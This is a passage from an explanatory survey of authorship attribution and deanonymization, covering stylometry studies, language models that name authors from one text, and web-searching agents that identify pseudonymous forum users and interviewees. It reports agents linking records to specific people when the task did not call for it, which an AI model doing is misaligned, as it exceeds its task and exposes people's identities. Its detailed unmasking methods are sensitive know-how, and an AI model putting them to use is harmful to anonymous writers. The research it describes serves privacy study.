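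The word "upon" was especially useful. Hamilton used it roughly three times per 1,000 words and Madison roughly once per 5,000, so we would expect a 2,000-word essay to contain six uses if Hamilton wrote it and 0.4 if Madison did. If each use is independent of the others, the probability that the word never appears is e⁻⁶, or 0.25%, for Hamilton and e⁻⁰·⁴, or 67%, for Madison. Its absence therefore multiplies the odds in Madison's favour by about 270, or eight points of match weight. The true figure is lower because writers tend to use a word in clusters. Mosteller and Wallace combined the evidence from many such words and concluded that Madison had written all twelve disputed essays.

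Few words are as informative as "upon". In *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), the privacy researcher Arvind Narayanan gives the example of "since" and "because", which different people use in different proportions. Knowing someone's proportion typically provides less than one bit of information, so a distinctive profile needs many such measurements. The useful words also differ between pairs of authors, so "upon" may be useless for telling two other writers apart.

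Koppel, Schler and Messeri, in *Authorship Attribution in Law Enforcement Scenarios*, explain that a good feature stays constant within one author's writing and varies between authors. Besides function words, researchers have relied mainly on three kinds:

- Syntax. Parsing whole sentences is slow and unreliable, so software usually counts short sequences of parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun.
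- Character sequences, usually three or four characters long. These pick up spelling, word endings and punctuation, but also some of the topic.
- Idiosyncrasies, such as invented words and habitual mistakes. These work best on unedited text, and they can reveal facts as well. Koppel and colleagues could tell which of five native languages a writer of English had more than 80% of the time, partly from errors such as "comit", which was typical of Spanish speakers.

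The software turns each text into a long list of frequencies. It can then pick the candidate whose list is most similar to the unknown text's, or train a classifier on samples from each candidate. In *Authorship Attribution*, Koppel, Schler and Argamon (2013) compared several classifiers on posts by 20 bloggers. Classifiers using only function words identified the right blogger 63% of the time at best, while those using common content words and character sequences together reached 86%. Some of that gain probably came from topic, since a blogger who always writes about baseball is easy to recognise by vocabulary.

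### More candidates and shorter texts

Early studies often had two or three candidates and at least 10,000 words by each. To test harder conditions, Luyckx and Daelemans collected Dutch essays of about 1,400 words by 145 students. All the students wrote about the same documentary, so topic could reveal very little about who wrote which essay. They cut each essay into ten fragments, trained a classifier on most of them and tested it on the rest. Luyckx and Daelemans later repeated the work on the same essays in *The effect of author set size and data size in authorship attribution*.

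| Candidates | Correct in the 2008 study | Correct in the later study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 97% | about 80% |
| 5 | 88% | 51% |
| 10 | 82% | 38% |
| 20 | 76% | 32% |
| 145 | 34% | 11% |

Both columns come from fragments of about 140 words, and the later study had slightly more training text, so the amount of text can't explain the gap between them. The method matters a lot, since a different standard classifier raised the later study's accuracy with 145 candidates from 11% to 24%. The absolute figures therefore deserve little weight, but both studies show accuracy declining steeply. Even 11% is well above the 0.7% expected by chance.

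Cutting the known text hurt too. With only one fragment of training text per student, accuracy among the 145 was about 3%.

Luyckx and Daelemans also tried a more realistic task in 2008. For each student, the software had to decide whether a fragment was by that student or by one of the other 144. At one setting, 56% of the fragments it attributed to the student were correct (precision), but it found only 7% of the student's fragments (recall). The setting with the highest recall found 25% of them, at a precision of 26%. According to the paper's introduction, the software correctly classified up to 56% of the student's fragments, but this mistakes precision for recall.

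### Thousands of bloggers

Attribution is more precise when the software can abstain. In an experiment on 10,000 blogs, Koppel and colleagues removed the last 500 to 600 words of each blog and tried to match each excerpt to its blog. The best of three simple similarity measures was right 36% of the time. The researchers then had the software name a blogger only when one stood out clearly, much as the Netflix attack did with film ratings. Precision rose to 90% at 30% recall. With only 200 words of unknown text, precision at the same recall was 82%.

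Koppel and colleagues' later method compares texts by their four-character sequences, using 2,000 words of known text per blogger and 500 words of unknown text. With 10,000 candidates, the most similar blogger was the true author of 46% of texts. To decide when to abstain, they repeated the comparison 100 times, each time with a random 40% of the sequences. A blogger who didn't write the text may happen to be the closest match in some of these comparisons, but is unlikely to be the closest in nearly all of them. With 1,000 candidates, accepting only bloggers who came first about 90 or more times gave 93.2% precision and 39.3% recall.

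In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (2012), Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues increased the pool to 100,000 blogs. They typically removed three posts from a blog, then tried to identify that blog using about 1,200 features chosen to reflect style rather than topic. The correct blog ranked first in 20% of searches and in the top 20 in 35%. For authors with 40 to 50 known posts, about twice the average, it ranked first in 30% to 35% of searches.

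The software raised its precision from 20% to over 80% by abstaining on weak matches, while its recall only halved, to 10%. If an attacker ran it on all 100,000 bloggers, it would name about 10,000 correctly and up to 2,500 wrongly. That would be alarming for anonymous bloggers as a group, although each would still have a 90% chance of not being correctly named.

Style is more useful when combined with other evidence. Suppose we treat "ranks in the top 20" as one more field in a match score. The right author passes 35% of the time and a random stranger only 0.02% of the time, so a pass adds about 10.8 points. In the earlier example, agreement on a person's city added 9.8. Failing to reach the top 20 subtracts only 0.6 points, because the right author fails so often. Style probably overlaps little with facts such as a person's employer, so most of its points should add to the points from those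 facts. Narayanan expected investigators to combine evidence in this way, using the software to produce a shortlist and then checking topic, location or login times.

### A different topic or platform

In most of these tests, the known and unknown texts came from the same blog. An anonymous blogger's known writing is more likely to be elsewhere, perhaps on a different subject.

Koppel and colleagues describe software that could distinguish Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The House of the Seven Gables* from his other work with over 98% accuracy, about as easily as from works by Melville or Cooper. But only a few words separated it from Hawthorne's *The Scarlet Letter*, such as "she", which is more common in *The House of the Seven Gables*, and "he", which is more common in *The Scarlet Letter*. When the researchers repeatedly removed the most useful words, the software soon could no longer tell Hawthorne's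 books apart, but it could still distinguish them from the other authors' works for much longer. This technique, called unmasking, works well on books but fails on short texts, which contain too little evidence beyond the removed words.

Narayanan and colleagues tested whether writing style could link two blogs by the same author. They found about 2,000 such pairs from Google profiles that listed more than one blog, then used one blog from each pair to search for the other among 99,999 blogs. The right blog ranked first about 12% of the time. Abstaining from low-confidence matches raised precision to just over 50% but halved recall, which would leave recall at about 6%. The bloggers had listed their blogs publicly, so they were presumably not trying to hide the connection.

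Accuracy drops more when the known and unknown texts come from different platforms. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, tested people who had written at least 10,000 words on both Twitter and either a WordPress blog or Reddit. They grouped the writing into documents of about 500 words and gave the software up to 50 candidates. Standard methods identified the author 83.5% of the time within a single platform and 34.3% of the time across platforms.

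In one test on ten authors, using only the features that were most stable across platforms lowered accuracy from 37.6% to 31.2%. The habits that best distinguish people seem to be among those that change most when they move from a blog to Twitter.

Overdorf and Greenstadt had more success with three other changes:

1. They added tweets by unrelated people to the training data, so that the classifier could learn which habits are common on Twitter in general.
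2. They divided a longer unknown account into pieces of about 500 words, and averaged the results.
3. When both accounts were long, they trained classifiers in both directions and multiplied the two probabilities, so that a match needed support from both.

These changes raised accuracy to as much as 70%, so when people have written enough, much of the accuracy lost across platforms can be recovered. In every test, however, the true author was among the candidates, and few people qualified. Overdorf and Greenstadt collected data on thousands of people with a blog and a Twitter account, but only about 200 had written 10,000 words on each.

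### Real duplicate accounts

The third change came from *Doppelgänger Finder* (Afroz, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, 2014), which introduced a method for finding people with several accounts on criminal forums. The researchers used leaked databases from four forums, mostly in Russian, German and English. The messages were short and full of slang, and often included lists of stolen card numbers, which the researchers had to remove before measuring anyone's style.

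Given a set of suspects, the software correctly attributed 77% to 84% of the private messages. To find duplicate accounts, it removed one account at a time, trained a classifier on the others, and checked which of them the removed account's messages most resembled. It judged that two accounts probably belonged to the same person if each resembled the other strongly enough. On the forums, this method had a precision of 85% and a recall of 82%. The researchers also ran it on a German forum for which they had no list of known duplicates, and found at least ten previously unknown pairs by checking the results by hand.

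This is strong evidence because the accounts were really separate and their owners had reason to hide the connection, as the forums banned people for having duplicates. Earlier methods had mostly been tested by splitting one person's writing in two, and Afroz and colleagues found that those methods did worse on separate accounts that people had created themselves. Lermen and colleagues' tests on split Reddit histories may also overstate how well their language-model pipeline would link such accounts.

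The method needs plenty of text. According to Overdorf and Greenstadt, about 4,500 words are enough to train a good model of an author. Only about 4,000 of the 77,000 accounts on the four forums had written that much, which is about 5% of all accounts and 9% of those that had posted anything. Stylometry on this scale therefore threatens prolific writers far more than occasional ones.

### Learned style embeddings

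Methods like these need a person to choose the features, and many need a new classifier for every set of candidates. Neural networks removed both requirements. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) describes contrastive learning as common to these neural methods. The network turns each of many samples from many authors into an embedding. Training moves embeddings of samples by the same author closer together and those by different authors further apart.

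Usernames show which posts come from the same account, so researchers can train a network on huge numbers of social media posts without anyone labelling them. The network can then compare accounts that were not in its training data. Khan and colleagues designed theirs to accept anything from a single post to months of activity, and it linked such accounts accurately even from small samples.

Accurate linking doesn't prove that a network recognises style. Khan and colleagues gave their network information about each post as well as its text, while Narayanan and colleagues deliberately excluded topic. Even with text alone, a contrastive network may learn to recognise topics, because people tend to keep writing about the same things. Matching by topic is still useful to an attacker, but it may fail when someone uses a second account for a different interest.

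Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, tested whether such networks work on unfamiliar kinds of writing. They trained on one of three sources (Amazon reviews, fan fiction and Reddit comments) and tested on another. The representations transferred well between some sources and poorly between others. Networks trained this way were probably the strongest general method before large language models, but moving between platforms remained a problem.

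### Disguise and imitation

Stylometry also assumes that people write naturally. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) tested what happens when they don't. According to Overdorf and Greenstadt's summary, authors who deliberately changed their style became very difficult to identify, and authors could imitate someone else well enough that the software attributed the imitation to that person about as readily as it did the person's own work. Imitation is more worrying for bystanders because it could direct suspicion at an innocent person.

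Narayanan likewise reported that changing one's style by hand seemed enough to defeat the 2012 attack on blogs. But someone with a lasting pseudonym has to keep up the disguise for years, so *Adversarial Stylometry* is better evidence about a single leaked document than about an account with thousands of posts.

Overdorf and Greenstadt studied three real cases in which people wrote under an invented persona and later acknowledged it. In each case, the software had to pick the author from ten candidates, using known writing from a different platform.

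| Persona | Standard method | With averaging | With general text from the persona's platform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parody blog | 70% | 100% | 87% |
| Parody Twitter account | 3% | 0% | 22% |
| Pen name on Twitter | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Random guessing would give 10%. The parody blogger was easy to identify despite writing as somebody else for 53,000 words. The software almost never identified the person behind the pen name, even with 171,000 words of that person's known writing and 30,000 words under the pen name. A large sample evidently doesn't guarantee identification when both the persona and the platform have changed. With only three cases, we can't tell which change mattered more.

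Overdorf and Greenstadt cite an earlier study by Afroz and colleagues in which a classifier trained on deceptive writing could detect that an author had disguised or imitated a style. This doesn't identify the author, but an investigator could take it as a reason to distrust the style score and look for other evidence.

Writing in an unfamiliar style takes effort, so Afroz, Caliskan Islam and colleagues released Anonymouth, a tool to help people make their writing anonymous, which they list in *Stylometry and Online Underground Markets* (2012). In the same year, Narayanan still considered fully automatic disguise an unsolved problem.

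### Language models and the older predictions

Stylometry research from before language models supported three fairly clear predictions: an attacker would need long samples of each candidate's writing, accuracy would fall when those samples came from a different platform than the anonymous text, and people who deliberately changed their style would usually avoid identification.

Language models have weakened the first prediction most clearly. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reviews a method in which Llama 3, a general-purpose model, identifies which of ten authors wrote a text after seeing one example by each. The model was right about 85% of the time on film reviews and blogs. Luyckx and Daelemans reported 82% for ten authors in 2008, but they needed more than 1,000 words by each author and trained a classifier for the task. The data differ too much for these percentages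 to show which method is more accurate, but the results suggest that a model can now reach useful accuracy on small pools of authors with much less preparation.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, which makes larger pools of candidates harder to search. The same review describes a tournament in which a model compares small groups of candidates and the winners go on to the next round. In a test on computer programs, this method picked the right author from among hundreds about two-thirds of the time, using one reference program from each. Programs may well carry different clues from forum posts, so this is only indirect evidence about pseudonymous accounts.

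If each of the 100,000 candidates in a pool like Narayanan's had 2,000 words of known writing, a model that read every sample would have to read 200 million words for each unknown author. It would make more sense to find a shortlist with embeddings, which take much less compute, and have the model read only that, as Lermen and colleagues do with their summaries.

But those summaries may discard much of the evidence about style. Lermen and colleagues' models do extract writing style, but a description such as "writes informally and rarely uses capitals" fits many people. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), models identified authors with up to 43.3% accuracy from samples of each candidate's writing, but with at most 33.3% from descriptions of each candidate's style. Each description was based on a single sample, and descriptions based on several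 might do better. A pipeline that kept some of the original text for its final comparison might therefore find matches that the current one misses.

Prompting a model to judge authorship may also be a poor way to use it. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the probabilities that a model gives to words. Roughly, two texts are more likely to share an author if an example of one's style makes the other's wording easier to predict. This method was much better than prompting models of similar size at deciding whether two texts had the same author. With a large enough model, it was also competitive with or better than networks trained by contrastive learning in most settings. The uplift over the best specialised methods therefore looks modest so far, although a general-purpose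 model needs no labelled examples of authorship.

Other uses of language models still depend on long samples. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small model from scratch on the books of each of eight authors. Each model predicted new text by its own author better than text by the others. The method also supported the view that Ruth Plumly Thompson, rather than L. Frank Baum, wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book. As with the Federalist Papers, there was a short list of candidates and plenty of text, but few people who post under a pseudonym have published several books.

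The prediction about platforms probably still holds for style, but it matters less to an attacker who can also use content. Someone who writes long paragraphs on a blog and short fragments on Twitter may still mention the same job and home town on both. For the same reason, disguising one's style gives little protection to a person who keeps mentioning those facts.

Language models could also make disguise much easier by rewriting every post before its author publishes it. This should remove spelling mistakes and change many habits of phrasing. But the rewriting experiments by Staab and colleagues measured whether an attacker could still infer facts such as age and location, not whether the attacker could match the text to the author's other writing. A rewritten post may keep the author's order of ideas or choice of examples, which a model may detect even if a count of function words would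 not. Rewriting new posts also does not protect old ones, and Narayanan warned in 2012 that sensitive text already published anonymously would remain at risk.

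## Naming an author from a single text

The methods in the previous section mostly compare an anonymous text with known writing by each candidate. Some language models can now name an author from the anonymous text alone, apparently because their training data included much of that author's other writing.

In an early example, described in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 the first 125 words of an unpublished column, and it named her. It also identified her from a school progress report and from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It failed on texts by friends of hers who publish little under their own names. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the writer Tom Chivers was also named when he tried a passage from his 2019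 book, although the book may have been in the model's training data.

### A test on 18,677 texts

A much larger test followed in November 2026. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues showed five models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, candidate list or writing samples. The researchers chose texts whose authorship had never been public, or that first appeared online in late September 2026 or later, to keep the models from remembering the answers.

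Most of the texts were peer reviews for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), by 3,342 reviewers. One of the researchers had helped to run the conference and so knew who wrote each review. He ran this part of the test alone and reported only totals. These are the percentages of texts for which each model named the right author:

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
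| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Private reviews by six volunteers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Signed reviews from 47 journals | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| New papers on language processing | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
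| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

The 55.5% is a share of reviews, not reviewers, and it allows for small differences in how a name is written. With exact matching, it falls to 50.2%. Both figures are high for a model that could have answered with any name.

Machine-learning researchers, including the six volunteers, are easy to identify, though, because they publish a lot and much of their work is free to read online. Fable 5.2 did much worse on the journal reviews, which came from other fields. A detector labelled about half of the journal reviews as AI-written. With those excluded, Fable 5.2 named 39% of the reviewers.

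For the Reddit comments, the models had to give the username of the account that posted each comment. A correct answer doesn't reveal a real person. Linking a comment to its author's second account, which they might use to discuss something else, would presumably be harder. The comments also had at least 200 words each, which is long for Reddit.

Accuracy depended heavily on how much the user had posted in the same forum over a year:

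| Posts and comments in that forum | Comments tested | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1 to 50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51 to 200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201 to 500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

The 2% in the first row represents a single comment. The 13% in the second row is more worrying because it covers people who post once a week or less. Active users contributed more of the comments, so the identification rate is lower when counted by comment than by person. Fable 5.2 identified 26% of the users at least once.

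Fable 5.2's confidence was also a good guide to which of its answers were right. Over all the texts except the two sets of confidential reviews, it was right 27% of the time. It gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Somebody who used only those answers would still learn who wrote about 22% of the texts. The confidence of DeepSeek's model was no use as a guide, since it averaged 43% and the model was right only 5% of the time.

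Asking the model the same question several times gives another check on its answer, much like the repeated comparisons Koppel and colleagues used to decide when to abstain. The researchers showed 1,240 of the Reddit comments to Fable 5.2 five times each. The model gave the same username every time for 404 of them, and 310 of those answers (77%) were correct.

### Training data in place of samples

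Desai and colleagues could not inspect the models' training data, so they asked each model to rate its familiarity with a person from 0 to 3, given only the name or username. The ratings predicted very well whether the model could name the author of a text. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of those by people it rated 0. For fiction, Opus 5.5 named the writer of 40 of the 71 stories by people it rated 1.5 or higher, but only 1 of the other 135.

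Fable 5.2 named the author of all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but of only 4% of stories by writers with no Goodreads profile. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that accuracy rose with the number of Google hits for an author, most steeply for the best models. Well-known authors might simply be easier to recognise, since a distinctive style may make a novelist more likely to become famous.

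But fame can't explain the results on Reddit, where hardly anyone is famous. Among accounts with similar posting activity, Opus 5.5 identified 17% to 56% of those it rated as familiar and at most 14% of the others. The researchers also gave it only a username and a forum for each of 565 accounts, had it write two comments in that user's style, and then asked it who had written them. It named the target from at least one imitation for 45% of the accounts that it had rated as familiar and identified from real comments, and for none of the accounts that met neither condition. The model must therefore have stored something about how particular users write or what they write about.

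Stored information may still be hard for a model to retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95% to 98% of the facts when given the preceding passage, which shows that the models had stored them. Without reasoning first, however, the best models failed to answer ordinary questions about 25% to 33% of the facts. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and it helped most with obscure ones.

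More reasoning seems to help a model most with authors who are slightly familiar to it. Desai and colleagues varied how much Fable 5.2 reasoned about comments from 216 Reddit accounts. For very familiar accounts, it named the right author about 90% of the time at every setting. For slightly familiar accounts, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest. That group had only 19 accounts, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gained most on slightly familiar accounts. For unfamiliar accounts, Fable 5.2's accuracy was zero until the highest setting, where it reached 8%. More reasoning therefore increases the risk for people with a modest public record, but only slightly for people with almost none.

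### Style or subject?

A reviewer usually works on the same subject as the paper under review, which greatly reduces the number of likely candidates. Identifying one of 3,342 reviewers with even odds of being right takes about 11.7 points of match weight. A subject that one reviewer in 100 works on provides up to 6.6 of those points. The model could then find the rest in the reviewer's style, opinions or favourite references.

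In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) tested how well models could identify a paper's author from its subject alone, showing them only the title and abstract. An older open-weight model picked the right author from five candidates 42% of the time, and twenty graduate researchers did so 11% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the model did about twice as well as chance. The paper describes a nearly fourfold improvement because it compares the model with the researchers, who did worse than chance.

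The results depended heavily on who the other four candidates were. When they came from unrelated fields, the model narrowed the five names to 1.8 on average and kept the right one 84% of the time. When they worked on the most closely related subjects, it kept 2.8 names on average and included the right one 51% of the time. Picking 2.8 of the five names at random would have done slightly better, at 56%. These models could use a text's subject to find the right group of specialists, but it gave them little help in telling those specialists apart.

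Desai and colleagues ran similar controls with Opus 5.5. On 34 new papers that a detector judged to be human-written, the model named at least one author 12% of the time from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. On the journal reviews that didn't look AI-written, it correctly guessed the reviewer 2% of the time from the reviewed paper's title and abstract, and 28% from the review itself. So knowing what a paper is about is often enough to guess an author, but almost never the reviewer.

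The difference must come from something in the review, though not necessarily its style. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the journal reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. Anonymous review has long had this weakness. Desai and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Hill and Provost that identified authors 40% to 45% of the time from citations alone. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained a self-citation, so most of the model's correct answers relied on something else.

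The nearest thing to a test of style was an experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon rewrote texts to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning. The researchers made two rewrites of each text and averaged the results:

| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Gemini 4 Argon, original | Gemini 4 Argon, rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private reviews | 41% | 16% | 41% | 15% |
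| Journal reviews | 21% | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Papers | 35% | 31% | 32% | 25% |

Accuracy on the private reviews fell by more than 60%, so exact wording seems to matter a lot for machine-learning reviews. It seems to matter much less for papers, whose authors can be identified from the content. However, rewriting a text doesn't cleanly separate its wording from its content. A rewrite may leave some of the style intact, or it may obscure identifying details and make the text read like AI prose, which models rarely attribute to the right person.

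None of these controls used the 15,136 ICML reviews, so we don't know how much of the main result comes from style and how much from subject. The private reviews are the closest substitute, but they come from only six people. I would guess that a reviewer's subject and choice of references typically narrow the candidates to a few people, and that wording is often what distinguishes the author from the others.

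The models' explanations don't establish how they identified an author. They cite both content and style, and in a sample of them, another model judged 96% of the factual claims it could check to be true. But a claim can be true without being what led the model to the name. Piper thought the explanations she received were often nonsense, even when the name was right. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025), a study of short literary passages, found that model families seem to differ in how much they rely on recognising style and how much on remembering the source.

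### What happened to the old requirements

The attacker no longer has to collect samples of each candidate's writing, which was the largest practical obstacle in the older research. The samples still have to exist, but the model's developer has already collected them for millions of people. The older methods remain the better choice against someone whose writing is not in the model's training data, such as a member of a private forum whose database has leaked.

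A candidate list is no longer necessary either, although it still helps. ICML publishes the names of its reviewers, except those who opt out. Giving Fable 5.2 this list of 3,672 names raised its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews from 55% to 76%. Because some reviewers were missing from the list, the highest possible score was 84%, so the model identified about nine in ten of those it could have. This fits another of Calderon and colleagues' findings, that models often fail to produce an answer when a question reverses the order in which they learned a fact, but can still recognise it in a multiple-choice test. Going from a text to its author may be such a reversal, and a list of candidates makes it a multiple-choice question.

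A short anonymous text can be enough, as it sometimes was for the older methods, but longer texts are still easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 4 of the 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of the 30 over 4,000 words, though the longer stories may also have come from better-known writers.

The older prediction that authors are much harder to identify across different kinds of writing has weakened more unexpectedly than any other. Overdorf and Greenstadt's software did much worse when the known and anonymous texts came from different platforms. But Fable 5.2 named who wrote more than half of the ICML reviews, even though reviewers' public writing is mostly papers, which read quite differently from reviews. A change of format matters less when the subject stays the same. Piper's results suggest that some writers are recognisable even when the subject changes too, but she has published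 far more than most people.

When Piper tried messages by a friend with little public writing, the model wrongly named other people from the same chat group, including Piper herself. She suggests that friends pick up each other's writing habits. If so, a model that can't identify the real author may wrongly name someone close to them.

### Defences

Rewriting protected the best-known authors least. In a test on 34 stories by writers very familiar to Opus 5.5, the model named the right author 32 times before rewriting and 27.5 times, on average, afterwards. The researchers didn't test Fable 5.2 on the rewritten stories, but it would probably have named more authors than Opus 5.5. Writers who changed their style by hand usually defeated the older software, but that software used only style to identify them.

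Leaving the writing entirely to an AI may give more protection. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of the journal reviews that the detector labelled as AI-written, compared with 45% of those labelled as human-written. The people who used AI may have been less well known to begin with, so the writing may not explain all of the gap.

Developers could also have their models refuse. In the main experiment, even the models that refused most did so for under 2% of texts. But when the researchers gave Fable 5.2 500 Reddit comments under four conditions, it refused between 16 and 443 times, depending on the wording of the request and how they accessed the model. The main reason given in its refusals was the harm of naming the wrong person. Developers can evidently make refusals common, though these were far from consistent. As with profiling, people can also use a downloadable model instead. The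 only one in this test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, identified very few authors, but the researchers did not test stronger ones that exist.

Deleting old posts can't remove what models have already learned from them, but it might keep the posts out of later models' training data if nobody has kept a copy.

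## Agents that search the open web

An agent with web access can search for staff pages, conference programmes or local news that fit a set of posts, then choose which of the people it finds to check. It is not limited to people in its training data, as a model working from memory is, or to a supplied pool of candidates, as a matching pipeline is.

### What an agent adds to a fixed pipeline

An agent decides what to do next after seeing each result, whereas a fixed pipeline runs the same stages in the same order for everyone. For example, an invented account's posts might suggest that its owner is a marine biologist who lives in a small coastal town and plays in a brass band. The agent might start with marine biologists and find two at a local research station who seem to fit. A dated news item shows that one moved to the town years after the account first mentioned it, so the agent drops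 that candidate. The other appears in a report of a band concert. If neither had fitted, the agent could have started again from the band.

Each search serves as the blocking step in record linkage. A fixed blocking rule permanently misses some true matches, but an agent can search on a different feature if it notices that nobody fits well. It still can't find someone who has no public page under their own name, or tell how many other people fit the same facts but don't appear in the search results.

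An agent can check an uncertain candidate, much as the clerk reviewed uncertain pairs, by looking for another fact, such as where the candidate went to university. In the earlier example of match scores, a candidate in a pool of 89,000 who agreed with an account on city and occupation but not on hobby had odds of 1.6 to 1 of being a match. If the new fact is as informative as the hobby, agreement raises the odds to about 190 to 1 and disagreement lowers them to about 0.65 to 1.

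This works only if the agent counts disagreements as well as agreements. Suppose each detail has an 80% chance of agreeing for the right person and a 5% chance of agreeing by accident for the wrong one. If the agent checks 20 more details about the wrong person, there is a 64% chance that at least one agrees, and each agreement multiplies the odds that the match is correct by 16. An agent that noticed only the agreements could confidently identify a stranger as the person it was looking for. Each disagreement should divide the odds by nearly five, so the other details would normally rule the stranger out.

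The sources also need to be independent. A staff page, a conference biography and a professional profile often repeat the same paragraph written by the person themselves, so a job title that appears in all three may be only one piece of evidence.

Agents sometimes take these steps without being asked. InferLink, a benchmark by Ko and colleagues, varies the kind of clues available, what the attacker knows and how the request is framed. Agents linked records to individuals even when the task didn't call for identifying anyone, and did so more often when it asked them to identify people.

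Agents are also harder to study because they choose their own steps. Lermen and colleagues point out that their agent gives a single pair of figures for precision and recall, whereas a pipeline with an adjustable threshold gives a whole curve. They also can't separate the model's contribution from the search engine's, so a better search engine might account for some of the improvement that people attribute to better models.

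### Scientists in published interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, including 125 with scientists. An AI interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent research project, and Anthropic had redacted some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to find the publications the scientists were talking about.

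A model picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned a published work. An agent then searched the web for matching publications, rated its confidence in each, and gave reasons for and against the match. Li repeated the search until no new matches appeared at the highest confidence level. Seven interviews had such a match, and Li accepted six after comparing the publications with the transcripts by hand. For the seventh, the agent had found similar work by an overlapping group of authors, but the project discussed in the interview was probably still under review.

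The agent identified a publication in six of the 24 cases, but this doesn't always identify the interviewee. A thesis has only one author, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates unless the interview reveals something about the speaker's part in the work. Li reports that the agent uniquely identified some of the interviewees but does not say how many. The six cases represent only 5% of all the scientists interviewed, because most of the scientists didn't mention a published work.

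The matches seem solid because they rested on several details, including methods, results, timelines and team makeup. Some scientists revealed these details gradually, in reply to the interviewer's follow-up questions. No single answer would have identified them, which makes it hard for a participant to notice when they have said too much.

An interview can also become easier to identify after its release. The seventh scientist's paper may since have come out, and the same search might now find it. Li told Anthropic about the results the day after the release and suggested taking the data down, at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their transcripts published, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the description of the dataset but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

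Lermen and colleagues later ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists' transcripts. It proposed 11 names. The researchers accepted nine and rejected two because the transcripts partly contradicted the person's academic record. They conclude that their agent found 50% more matches than Li's. But they also tried more transcripts, and the success rates were almost the same, at 27% for their agent and 25% for Li's, so the two tests give little reason to think either agent was better. Precision is also uncertain, because finding no contradiction doesn't prove that a name is right.

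### Forum users with their identifiers removed

Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 338 Hacker News users whose identities were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts as a profile of stated and inferred facts, then removed anything that directly identified the person. The agent received only this edited profile and had to find the person's name.

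The editing followed a simple rule, which was whether a web search for an item would lead straight to the owner of the account:

- It removed personal websites, blogs, social media handles and code repositories.
- It replaced the names of distinctive projects that the person had founded with general descriptions.
- It kept institutions, places, demographics, interests, technical skills, local businesses and the names of colleagues.

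Some of the details it kept are still very informative. Searching for a colleague's name finds the colleague, but it may also find the page of a 30-person team that includes the account's owner. Narrowing 100 million people down to 30 adds about 22 points of match weight, more than twice as much as the city did in the earlier example.

The researchers ran the same kind of test on two small groups of Reddit users. One consisted of 25 academics whose usernames contained their real names. The other consisted of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn addresses in a forum on software careers to get advice on their CVs. These are the results, along with those for the interviews:

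| People sought | Number | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 67% | 90% |
| Reddit academics | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit career posters | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 25% | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 27% | 82% |

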